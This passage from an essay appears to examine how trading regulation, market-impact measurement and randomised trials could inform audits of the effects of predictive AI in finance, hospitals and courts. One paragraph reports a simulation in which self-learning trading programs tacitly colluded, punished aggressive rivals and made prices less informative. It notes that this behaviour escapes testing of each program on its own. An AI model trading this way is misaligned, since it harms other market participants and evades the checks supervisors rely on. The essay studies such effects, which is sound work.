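| Tests for disorderly trading | Effects on others | Behaviour in a simulated or replayed market |
| Price collars, order limits and throttles | Both | Orders blocked and strategies halted |
| Real-time monitoring | Both | Alerts, and what staff did about them |
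| Surveillance for manipulation | Effects on others | Suspicious trades investigated and reported |

None of these duties requires a firm to estimate how the market would have differed without its algorithm. The closest is the European Commission's requirement that firms adjust their market and credit risk limits to account for how the impact of their orders changes with prices and liquidity. The Commission does not prescribe how to measure that impact.

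### What ESMA's briefing adds

After a sudden crash in Nordic share prices in 2022, ESMA and national supervisors followed up in 2024 by examining how firms control orders before sending them. They found that most firms had such controls, but that practices varied and were "not always robust". The resulting briefing is non-binding (ESMA, 2026).

According to the briefing, firms must have hard blocks, which stop oversized orders and which traders cannot override. ESMA also strongly recommends soft blocks, which are warnings that traders can dismiss. When software splits a large order into small ones, ESMA expects the firm to check the running total as well as each piece, in case the software gets stuck in a loop. Firms should also count how often each control is triggered. ESMA does not require firms to measure the market impact of orders during the day and adjust the controls accordingly,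 but considers it good practice "when feasible".

ESMA also warns that small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, if a firm raised an algorithm's typical order size by 1% a week, it would be 68% larger after a year. The briefing lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes that may call for a new test.

RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA wants supervisors to check how firms' yearly assessments deal with it. ESMA also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It points out that an AI model may produce only a trading signal, which a conventional program then turns into orders, often with no person involved. It says firms should allow for the risks of such signals when they set their limits. A firm that tested only the conventional program could show that the program acts on signals correctly,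 but would not learn what happens when the signals are bad.

The EU's AI Act does not currently class algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses is subject to annual review. Credit scoring is on the list, as the law firm CMS points out in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA's view is that when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, the executing firm is responsible for compliance. CMS questions this because it is unclear how it would work in practice.

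Supervisors have begun to act on the briefing. The Dutch markets authority, AFM, said in *Expectations for the use of algorithmic trading further clarified* (2026) that it would request validation reports from a number of firms and banks in the third quarter of 2026, and that it expects trading algorithms to be explainable and auditable. In April 2026 it also warned that AI trading systems can contribute to manipulation without explicit coordination, as TradeInformer reported in *Dutch regulator AFM warns AI-driven trading raises manipulation risk, tightens algorithmic oversight*. Yearly assessments are badly suited to detecting this kind of manipulation because each firm examines its own algorithms. Algorithms from ten firms could each behave well alone and still cause trouble when they respond to one another.

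### What the FCA found at ten firms

In August 2025 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, which reports the results of an inspection of ten firms that trade with their own money. Officials read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested further data and met with the firms.

Self-assessments had improved since the previous review in 2018, and all ten firms had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market. Firms released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many scrutinized an established algorithm as closely as a new one when they took it to a new market. Some updated their simulations soon after each episode of market stress.

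Testing was weaker at other firms, whose simulations were unsophisticated or did not seem to cover a wide range of market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms from a vendor relied on the vendor's simulations. Some firms focused on whether an algorithm worked and considered misconduct mainly when they checked completed trades. By then other traders may already have lost money, which is a significant weakness for a rule meant to prevent market abuse.

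The FCA also found gaps in documentation. Some firms had out-of-date policies or had not defined what counts as a material change, and some self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. Compliance staff at some firms knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders. Many firms had tailored their market abuse surveillance to the kind of trading they did, but others had invested too little in it or left a few people to handle many alerts.

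The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) reports that the regulator gave all ten firms individual feedback and used attestations with two of them. In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it has done what the regulator required.

### The US rule and Knight Capital

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires a broker to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed its credit or capital limits, and orders that look mistaken because of their price, size or duplication. The Federal Register's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) explains that the broker must review the effectiveness of these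 controls at least once a year, and that its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Unlike RTS 6, the rule does not set out tests that an algorithm must pass before release.

The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to disused software called Power Peg. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so it would stop once the order was complete. Knight stopped using it in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

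In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. Technicians installed the code in stages on eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked. The staged release did not expose the mistake, probably because no orders with the flag arrived until the programme opened on 1 August.

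That morning, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders after customers had received all their shares. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

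A limit on the size of individual orders would probably not have helped much, because the average trade was only about 100 shares. But each customer order produced nearly 19,000 trades on average, so comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have exposed the fault almost immediately. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate control of this kind. Before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted shares built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop trading, and its final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

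An RTS 6 stress test would not have found the fault, because the router could handle millions of orders. An accuracy audit would also have missed it, because the failure did not involve a wrong prediction.

The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, it accounted for more than half of trading and the price moved by more than 10%. These figures do not show how prices would have moved without Knight, but it was probably the main cause of the moves in those 37 stocks, given its share of the trading. Some other traders got worse prices as a result and others got better ones, but the SEC's order gives no total for either group. Knight's $460 million loss cannot substitute for these totals, because much of that money presumably went to the traders on the other side.

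Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC also found that Knight's reviews were inadequate and that its chief executive's 2012 certificate was defective because it did not certify that the controls complied with the rule.

### Guidance on model risk

Banks also use models to predict defaults, price assets and detect money laundering. From 2011, US supervisors expected banks to manage these models according to guidance known as SR 11-7. One of its checks was outcomes analysis, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened. RiskTemplate (2026) mentions this check among the guidance's prescriptive parts.

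Outcomes analysis is an accuracy audit, so the lending model described earlier would pass it. The model would pass even though its predictions led the bank to charge applicants with a poor credit history higher interest, which raised their default rate from 70% to 75%.

On 17 April 2026 three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, introduced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The guidance covers some AI models but not generative or agentic ones, according to Patomak's *Banking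 Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*.

KPMG's *Model Risk Management* explains that if a bank departs from the new guidance, supervisors will object only when poor risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The guidance therefore has less force than RTS 6 or the market access rule, which are binding.

### Do the rules reduce harm?

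Evidence that firms comply with these rules does not show how much harm the rules prevent. The FCA judged its ten firms by their documents and controls, and did not report whether markets were calmer where controls were stronger. Knight failed after the market access rule took effect, but it had broken the rule, so its failure is little evidence of how well the rule works when firms follow it. The case is more useful for showing how controls could prevent harm, since Knight could hardly have built up positions worth billions if its $2 million limit had automatically stopped trading.

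The trigger counts that ESMA recommends would help firms adjust their controls, but they do not show whether a control blocked the right orders. If a price collar blocks 50 orders in a year, all 50 might have been errors that would have disturbed the market, or all 50 might have been sensible trades. Nobody observes what a blocked order would have done, just as nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A firm could investigate each blocked order and record whether it was a mistake, which would at least separate the errors from the false alarms.

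Serious failures are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. If a market averages one a year and a new rule halves that rate, a regulator would need about 47 years of records from before the rule and another 47 from after it for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, by the same calculation as for hospital trials. Small price disruptions are more common, so regulators could use them to evaluate the rule sooner, provided that it affects small and large disruptions in similar ways.

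Regulators could also compare firms, since ESMA found that their controls vary. But a firm with strict controls may have more careful staff or less risky strategies, and either could explain a better record. A regulator could avoid this problem by tightening price collars for a randomly chosen set of shares. It could then compare how often prices jump and quickly reverse in those shares and in the rest. It would also need to check whether the tighter collars had blocked legitimate trades or driven them into the other shares.

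## How trading measures its own effects

Large investors have a reason to estimate how far their orders moved prices, even though trading rules do not require firms to do so. A fund that pushes up the price of a share while buying it pays more for the rest of its order.

### Implementation shortfall

*The Implementation Shortfall* (Perold, 1988) introduced what became the standard measure of trading costs. Implementation shortfall is the difference between the results of a real portfolio and those of a paper portfolio in which every trade is completed in full, without fees, at the price when the manager decided to trade.

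Suppose a fund decides to buy 10,000 shares when the price is $50. It buys 8,000 at an average of $50.30, pays fees of one cent a share, and gives up on the rest. The price ends the day at $51. The paper portfolio has gained $10,000 and the real one $5,520, a shortfall of $4,480.

| Source of the shortfall | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Paying more than $50 | 8,000 × $0.30 | $2,400 |
| Fees | 8,000 × $0.01 | $80 |
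| Shares not bought | 2,000 × $1.00 | $2,000 |

*Tradable Risk Factors for Institutional and Retail Investors* compares well-known investment strategies on paper with versions that investors could trade, and finds a gap in returns of 2% to 4% a year.

The $2,400 in the example is not the fund's market impact, because the price might have risen without its order. The extra price per share splits into two parts:

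P_paid − P_decision = (P_paid − P_without) + (P_without − P_decision),

where P_without is the average price over the same hours if the fund had not traded. If that would have been $50.20, the fund's impact was 10 cents a share, or $800, and the other 20 cents would have gone on the price anyway. If the price would have slipped to $49.90, the impact was 40 cents. The shortfall is the same in both cases, and nobody observes P_without.

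The error also tends to be an overestimate, because funds buy shares they expect to rise. *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models* explains that a firm which treats the whole rise as its own impact will overestimate the cost of trading and place smaller orders than it should.

The paper portfolio is also an imperfect comparison case because its value depends on the $51 closing price, which the fund's own buying may have raised. If the price would have closed at $50.80 without the fund, $2,000 of the paper profit exists only because of the real trades.

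### The square-root rule

Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, define an investor's impact as the actual price change minus the change in the "market-without-me". This is the same comparison of potential outcomes that an auditor makes for a hospital alert. For a single order it is unobservable, but the average over many orders follows a simple rule:

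impact ≈ Y × σ × √(Q/V).

Here σ is the share's daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move), Q is the size of the order, V is the number of shares traded that day, and Y is a constant close to 1. With volatility of 2%, an order for 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 0.2%, and an order for 4% moves it by about 0.4%, so quadrupling the order only doubles the impact. Under this rule, the speed of trading hardly matters. An investor who accounts for 1% of trading until the order is complete has about the same impact as one who buys the same amount at 0.1% of trading.

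The largest test used Tokyo Stock Exchange records that identify the trader behind each order. Sato and Kanazawa (2024) studied every frequently traded share from 2012 to 2019 in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings*. They treated consecutive orders by one trader in the same direction as parts of a single large order, then estimated the power of Q that best fitted the price changes. The average across 2,299 sets of share data was 0.489, close to the 0.5 of a square root, with a standard deviation of 0.071. Simulated markets with a true power of exactly 0.5 gave the same average and nearly the same spread, so most of the variation between shares was probably sampling noise. The average value of Y was 0.84, which would make the 0.2% in the example about 0.17%.

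A smaller test used data on Apple shares that did not identify who placed each order. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) inferred 1,012 large orders from stretches of trading in which buyers or sellers clearly dominated. The estimated power was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.32 to 0.66. This method can count several investors' trades as one order, so Vasaikar halves the estimate of Y from 0.69 to 0.34. The method can also count the effect of news as impact. If good results lead many people to buy Apple shares at once, the price rises during a stretch dominated by buyers, whether or not their buying caused the rise.

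Outside auditors would usually have to work from public market data. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data so challenging?* (2025) fitted several impact models to such data and found that they did not reproduce the way prices respond to large orders. When an investor carries out a large order, the price moves quickly at first, then more slowly, and drops back sharply after the order ends.

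The rule also explains little of how the price moves on the day of any one order. *Co-impact* (Bucci, Mastromatteo and colleagues, 2018) studied 7.7 million orders by institutional investors in US shares. The square root fitted well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of daily volume, but even the paper's best formula explained only 0.35% of the variation in daily price changes. A fund that buys 1% of the day's volume can expect to raise the price by about 0.2%, but the price might easily move by 2% in either direction that day for other reasons.

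Researchers still disagree about why the rule holds. Bonart (2026), in *Diffusive in plain sight*, argues that if one investor's orders moved the price predictably, other traders would profit by anticipating the pattern until it disappeared. Each investor's impact therefore accumulates like a random walk, whose typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Bouchaud and colleagues object that a random walk's average position is zero however far it spreads, so the argument explains the variability of impact but not its average. They also doubt that traders could tell which anonymous orders come from the same investor. If traders can recognise only investors who trade in a regular stream, an isolated order should break the rule. Data from Capital Fund Management, where Bouchaud and his colleagues work, do not seem to show this, but they plan to check again.

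Most of this evidence comes from observing orders that investors chose to place, so price moves that would have happened anyway could bias the estimates. Bouchaud and colleagues report that the rule holds for many kinds of trading strategy. This is some reassurance, because strategies based on very different information are unlikely to share the same bias.

### Choosing at random how to trade

Firms can remove this bias by randomising. AHL Partners, which trades mainly in futures, uses algorithms to decide what to buy and sell. It can then give an order to a human trader or to an execution algorithm, which splits the order into small trades. In 2016, AHL chose between the two at random for orders within a set range of sizes. *Time series experiments and causal estimands* (2017) analyses the 2,271 orders in ten stock-index futures markets.

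The outcome was slippage, the gap between the average trade price and the market price, as a share of the market price. Method A did better than method B by 1.11 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point (p = 0.010). On a $10 million order, that is about $1,100. AHL did not disclose which method was the human one.

An order can also affect the next one, for instance if other traders notice the first and adjust their prices. The analysis found little sign in the pooled data that the method used for one order changed the slippage on either of the next two.

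Brokers' clients use automated systems called "algo wheels" to divide orders among competing algorithms. According to *Optimizing Broker Performance Evaluation through Intraday Modeling of Execution Cost* (2024), the success of algo wheels depends on precise estimates of each broker's performance, which market noise makes difficult. Suppose slippage on a day-long share order has a standard deviation of 100 basis points, and one algorithm's average slippage is five basis points lower than another's. By the formula used for hospital trials, a firm would need about 6,300 orders per algorithm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AHL could probably detect a much smaller difference because its orders typically took minutes, which left less time for unrelated price moves.

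Comparing two execution methods shows which one costs less, but not how much the order itself moved the price. To measure that, a firm can choose at random whether to buy or sell in some of its orders. Because these choices are unrelated to where the price was already heading, any average move in the direction of the trades is impact. The drawback is that the firm pays to make trades it doesn't want.

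Webster and Westray (2025), in *Getting More for Less*, propose a method that needs fewer random trades. They fit the impact model to ordinary orders, which are plentiful but biased, then use the scarce, unbiased random orders to decide how strongly to correct it. Their early results came from simulated data, and *Exploiting causal biases in market impact models* reported that nobody had yet tried the method in live trading.

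### Backtests of value-at-risk

Banks test their trading models in a way that leaves out the effects of trading. A bank's value-at-risk is the loss it expects to exceed only rarely, for example on one day in 100. To backtest the model, the bank compares each day's value-at-risk with the profit or loss that followed and counts the days when the loss was larger, called exceptions.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced a system for grading banks' risk models by counting exceptions, the days when losses exceed the model's figure. If that figure should be exceeded on one day in 100, an accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days. A bank with up to four is in the green zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone and has to hold more capital. Chance can put a model in the wrong zone. An accurate model has about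 an 11% chance of five or more exceptions, while a model whose losses exceed the figure on 2% of days has about a 44% chance of staying in the green zone.

In the cleanest version of this test, the bank revalues the positions it held at the previous day's close at today's prices, as if it had made no trades. This stops a good day's trading from hiding a bad forecast, but it also means the backtest measures only the forecast's accuracy. For example, if the bank holds $100 million of a share with 2% volatility and $1 billion of daily trading, selling the whole position in a day would push the price down by about 0.6%. The backtest leaves out that drop because it revalues the position without selling it. Supervisors may also ask for a comparison with the bank's actual trading results, but they still can't tell from a count of exceptions whether the bank's own selling helped to cause them.

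### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, on the day. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, published a reconstruction of the events that September.

They traced the crash to a market where traders were already nervous about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it held. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

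High-frequency traders, who use fast software to buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts and soon began passing them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of trading volume, so the extra volume led it to sell faster. If 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, such an algorithm tries to sell 1,800. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, it tries to sell 3,600, although no new buyer has arrived. A test on recorded prices would not have revealed this problem.

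The E-mini fell by more than 5% in under five minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software halted trading in it for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Many individual shares kept falling, and some traded at a penny. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier levels.

CME Group, which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, disputed the emphasis on the fund. It pointed out that the order was only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts, and that the fund did more than half of its selling while the price was rising again. The square-root rule partly supports this objection. An order of that size should move the price by about 0.2% if volatility is 2%, and by only about 1% even if volatility is 9%. But the rule is an average from mostly ordinary trading, and a modest order may move the price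 far more when few buyers remain. By 2:45, the offers to buy E-minis had shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level.

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues later examined the exchange's records and found that high-frequency traders had traded during the crash much as they had on the previous three days. A firm that checked whether its algorithm was behaving as designed might therefore have found nothing wrong.

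In 2015 US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to the 2010 flash crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel. The 2010 report on the crash had not mentioned him. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but investigators could not determine how far the price would have fallen without him. They had a time-stamped record of every order, but no way to observe the same market without his.

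### Effects that no single firm can measure

The economists Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin use the term "endogenous risk" for risk that arises from traders' reactions to one another. Their 2003 essay of that name compares it to the wobble in London's Millennium Bridge, which opened in June 2000 and closed within days. When the bridge swayed slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance. Because they all adjusted at the same time, their steps made the bridge sway more, which one person crossing alone would not have done.

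Value-at-risk limits can similarly make banks trade at the same time. Suppose five banks each hold $100 million of the same share and must reduce their holdings when volatility rises. Volatility goes from 1.6% to 2%, so each bank must sell $20 million to keep its risk constant. The market trades $1 billion of the share a day. A bank that considers only its own order, 2% of daily volume, expects to lower the price by about 0.28%. But Bucci and colleagues found that the market reacts to the net total of everyone's orders. Together the banks sell 10% of daily volume, and the price falls by about 0.63%. That fall may raise measured volatility again and force another round of sales. Each bank's volatility estimate can be accurate throughout, even though the banks' sales are making the market more volatile.

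Even if each bank ran a perfect test of its own effect, the tests would miss part of the banks' combined effect. If one bank could rerun the day without its own sales, the fall would shrink from 0.63% to 0.57%, and the bank would correctly conclude that it had added less than 0.07 percentage points. The five banks' estimates would add up to about 0.33 points, roughly half of their combined effect.

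Supervisors can look for such effects by studying many firms at once. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England ran a system-wide exercise with about 50 banks, insurers, pension funds, hedge funds and other firms. It described a severe market shock, asked each firm how it would respond, worked out how those responses would affect the others, and then asked again. The Bank found that some funds were counting on loans that banks did not expect to make. No firm could have discovered this from its own records. The exercise's weakness is that firms might not respond to a real panic in the way they said they would.

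Simulations can show how algorithms respond to one another over far more rounds than an exercise with people allows. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji built an artificial market in which trading programs learned by trial and error. The programs learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their joint profits and made prices less informative, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they could not communicate. In some conditions they learned to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. In others they all wrongly learned to avoid aggressive trades after bad luck with them. A supervisor who tested one program alone would miss the joint effect, because the program would simply look cautious. The programs were much simpler than commercial ones and trained in a stable market, so the result is a reason to test for this behaviour in real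 markets but does not show how common it is.

### A forecaster whom everyone follows

One participant can also have a large effect when others copy its decisions. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers an investor such as Warren Buffett, whose record is so good that the market follows him. In the example, Buffett buys a share at $30 and his purchase lifts the price to $33. Others buy too, so his prediction that the share will rise comes true, at least for a time. If the company's profits later disappoint, the price falls back.

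The same investor's warnings can be self-defeating. Suppose Buffett says that private equity (investment in companies that are not publicly traded) offers poor returns, and investors withdraw money. Levmore argues that private equity firms will then fund only their best prospects, raising their average return. For example, a firm might have five projects of equal size that would return 14%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 6%. Funding all five would earn 10% on average, but funding only the best three would earn 12%. Buffett would then look wrong, even if 10% was a poor return for the risk when he gave his warning.

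An accuracy audit would count Buffett's prediction about the share in his favor and his prediction about private equity against him. To judge his skill, Levmore would have him make predictions in secret, much like the hidden forecasts Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed. To measure his influence, an auditor would instead need to know what returns would have been if he had kept quiet and what happened to the two projects that lost their funding.

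Levmore's argument is theoretical, and he concedes that it would be hard to test because so much else affects private equity returns. The argument also depends on firms' ability to rank their prospects. If they choose no better than chance, having less money would not raise their average return. He expects that if the pattern repeats often enough, investors will learn it and the self-defeating effect will eventually disappear.

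### What other fields can borrow

Trading has several advantages that make effects easier to measure, and hospitals and courts mostly have only some of them.

| | Trading | Hospital alerts | Court risk scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the outcome | Usually seconds to days | Hours to months | Months or years |
| Records | Each order and trade, with its time | Treatments timed, but often not who read the alert | Decisions recorded, often apart from scores |
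| Common measure | Money | Survival, though pain and disability also matter | None that weighs liberty against crime |
| Ability to stop | Automatic halts, and some trades cancelled | Staff can switch off an alert but cannot undo a missed treatment | Judges can ignore a score, but time in jail is lost |

Speed matters partly because it provides more cases to compare. AHL compared its two methods on more than 2,000 orders in a year, and could have switched methods the next morning. A court that waits two years to see whether defendants reoffend may have replaced its risk score by then.

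Implementation shortfall, the common measure, counts only the cost to the investor who placed the order. But other people also trade at the price that the order moved, and if it rose, buyers pay more and sellers receive more. Investors measure their impact carefully because they pay for it, and they have much less reason to measure what it does to anyone else. A hospital or court that wanted to copy their methods would have to decide whose gains and losses to count.

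Some of these methods would also work outside trading. The decision price is useful because the fund records it before trading begins. A court could ask the judge to enter a provisional bail decision before seeing the risk score, then compare it with the final decision. This comparison would have the same flaw as implementation shortfall, since the judge might have changed the decision without seeing the score. If the court showed the score in only a random half of cases, it could use the other half to measure how often that happens.

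Choosing at random between two acceptable options also transfers well. AHL was willing to use either method for any order in the experiment, so no order was denied a method it was known to need. A hospital could do the same with two ways of calling the emergency team. It could also adapt Webster and Westray's idea by randomising a small share of borderline patients and using the results to correct an estimate from its full records. It should check the corrected estimate on further randomised patients before relying on it, since the method is unproven even in trading.

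System-wide exercises may be the most neglected of these tools outside finance. Suppose ten hospitals in a region use the same forecast of demand for intensive care, and each plans to transfer patients to the same neighbouring hospital when the forecast is high. Each plan might work if only one hospital used it, but the neighbouring hospital may not have room for patients from all ten. A health authority could discover this in an afternoon by giving all ten the same forecast and asking how many patients they would send.

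## Should audits of effects be required?

Audits of effects can be useful without being worth making compulsory. The argument for a legal duty has five premises:

1. Predictive systems change outcomes that matter to people.
2. Accuracy audits miss these changes.
3. Auditors can estimate the changes well enough to act on the results.
4. Existing law does not already require them to.
5. The gains from a duty exceed the costs.

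A premise in this debate may be true of bail scores but not of weather forecasts, so much of the dispute is about which systems an audit requirement should cover.

Researchers who favour measuring effects differ in what they ask for. Raji and colleagues want organisations to evaluate how systems change decisions and outcomes as standard practice. Liu and colleagues go further and want audits to be a regular, regulated procedure. Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025), in *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, argue that predictions which shape the world create new responsibilities for developers, deployers, regulators and policy-makers. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, take the strictest position. They would block many systems that make decisions about individuals unless the developers could show why they are not harmful.

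### Who is responsible for the outcome

A judge decides whether to jail a defendant, whatever a risk score recommends. One could conclude that the judge alone is responsible for the result, and that the score's developers need only make it accurate. Raji and colleagues hold that a system affects outcomes only by influencing decisions, which might seem to support this conclusion.

But a product can have effects through someone else's decision. Patients get prescription drugs only when doctors prescribe them, yet regulators still require manufacturers to test what the drugs do. An audit can measure what changed without settling who is to blame. Institutions also limit how freely people decide. Raji and colleagues mention a US state law that requires judges to follow a risk score's recommendation or record why they didn't. The legislature that passed such a law shares responsibility for what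 the judges do.

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a drug works in much the same way in any hospital, while a score's effects depend on the local threshold, the display and the staff. A vendor cannot measure those effects on its own. It makes sense to give the main duty to audit to the organisation that uses the system, and to require the vendor to supply the scores and version history that an auditor needs.

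The objection is much stronger for public forecasts. A pollster does not control how voters respond to a poll, and a government that held pollsters responsible for election results would gain power over what they publish. An audit requirement could exempt published forecasts and still cover institutions that use predictions to make decisions about people.

### When an accuracy audit is enough

Some decisions, like whether to carry an umbrella, need only a prediction, so requiring an audit of effects for them would waste money. Raji and colleagues think that pure prediction is enough in many cases, but Wang and colleagues say they found no such case among the problems they analyzed.

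The disagreement is partly about scope. Wang and colleagues study "predictive optimization", in which machine learning predicts a person's future and an institution uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. This definition excludes traffic forecasts and would also exclude a hospital's forecast of tomorrow's arrivals. Decisions about individuals are less likely to be umbrella problems. Wang and colleagues give the example of a student who will probably drop out because of a planned move to another city. Tutoring would do little for that student, but it might help another student with the same risk who is failing a course.

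A workable rule would let an organisation claim an exemption from the audit by giving evidence that it already knows the effects of acting on the prediction, and that the prediction does not change the outcome it predicts. A hospital could give this evidence for its staffing forecast in one page, but a court could not give it for a bail score.

A long record of accurate predictions should not exempt a system from audits of its effects, because self-fulfilling predictions also produce such a record, as *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter* (BMJ, 2021) points out.

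### Rare outcomes, small agencies and long delays

Suppose a county has 1,000 defendants a year and 20% of them miss court. A trial would need about 6,000 defendants with the score and 6,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. It would take 12 years, by which time the county would probably have replaced the score.

There is good reason not to require every agency to run its own trial, but twelve similar counties could finish one together in a year by following the same protocol. Each county would randomise its own cases, so that differences between counties did not distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues note that many jurisdictions lack the data and staff to build their own systems and buy them from vendors instead. Those vendors already deal with many agencies and could help organise a joint trial.

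A small agency can also learn from decisions, which change sooner and more visibly than outcomes. The same county would need only about 350 cases in each group to detect a rise in the release rate from 60% to 70%. If judges with the score release the same number and kinds of people in the trial as judges without it, the county has little reason to keep paying for the score.

Delays are harder to overcome. Wang and colleagues point out that a lender has to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay. An early measure such as missed payments can help if it reliably predicts default, but the lender has to check that link too.

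A trial may also change how professionals behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that they may pay more attention to a tool while researchers are watching. They also suggest that showing a score in only some cases could bias the results in either direction, because the score may stand out more or professionals may get used to ignoring it. Randomising by judge would avoid the second problem, but few courts have enough judges.

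How precise an estimate must be depends on the decision it informs. Suppose a trial of an inexpensive hospital alert gives an interval from one extra death per 1,000 patients to five fewer. The hospital might reasonably keep the alert while it collects more evidence. A court that found similar uncertainty about the effects of a score used in jailing decisions would have less justification for continuing to use it, because jail is certain to harm people.

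### What existing law measures

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already requires public bodies and certain private firms, including lenders that score credit, to write an assessment of a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Like any impact assessment, it forecasts effects rather than measuring them.

Developers must also monitor a high-risk system throughout its life, but the purpose is to check that it still meets the Act's requirements, such as appropriate accuracy. The Act comes closest to measuring effects by requiring reports of serious incidents, including deaths, when a link to the system is established or reasonably likely. Each incident is reported separately, so this duty could miss all 30 extra deaths in the tumour example. None of them would have looked like a malfunction, and the Act does not require anyone to compare death rates under the old and new policies.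 Organisations that use these systems must normally keep automatic logs for at least six months, but a study of reoffending over two years would need them for longer.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

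New York City requires an annual independent audit of automated tools that screen job candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool puts forward 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Without the tool, recruiters might have put forward 20 of those women or 40, but the ratio would be 0.75 in both cases, so it does not show whether the tool helped or harmed women. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the auditor does not have to track how the people hired perform.

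In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, assess its likely effects and monitor it for harm. Agencies have to state the benefit they expect, but the policy does not require a comparison that would show whether the benefit appeared. It also does not bind state courts, local schools or private hospitals.

Lawmakers could close much of this gap without creating a new kind of audit. The EU's monitoring duty, for example, could require developers and users to compare outcomes with those under a stated alternative. Most of the work would be linking records and arranging the comparison.

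Lawsuits are a poor substitute for required audits. Liu and colleagues describe a class action on behalf of disabled people in Idaho whose state-funded assistance had fallen by 20% to 30% without explanation. Their lawyers needed experts to help reverse-engineer the state's assessment, and found that many of its results were essentially arbitrary. A judge ordered the state to disclose and test the assessment, but the litigation continued. A lawyer from the case later told the US Senate that decades-long lawsuits by poor families were "not a viable plan" for governing AI.

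### Cost, delay and silence

An audit is worth its cost if its result could change an important decision. Suppose a hospital thinks a new alert has a 60% chance of producing health benefits worth $1 million a year and a 40% chance of doing $1 million of harm a year. Adopting it without a trial has an expected value of $200,000 a year. A trial that settled the question would let the hospital drop a harmful alert, raising the expected value to $600,000 a year. The trial would be worth $400,000 for each year in which the hospital used the result. If the possible benefit and harm were only $10,000 a year each, the trial would be worth $4,000 a year, probably less than it cost. Real trials are worth less because their answers are uncertain, but their value still increases with the stakes and the doubt.

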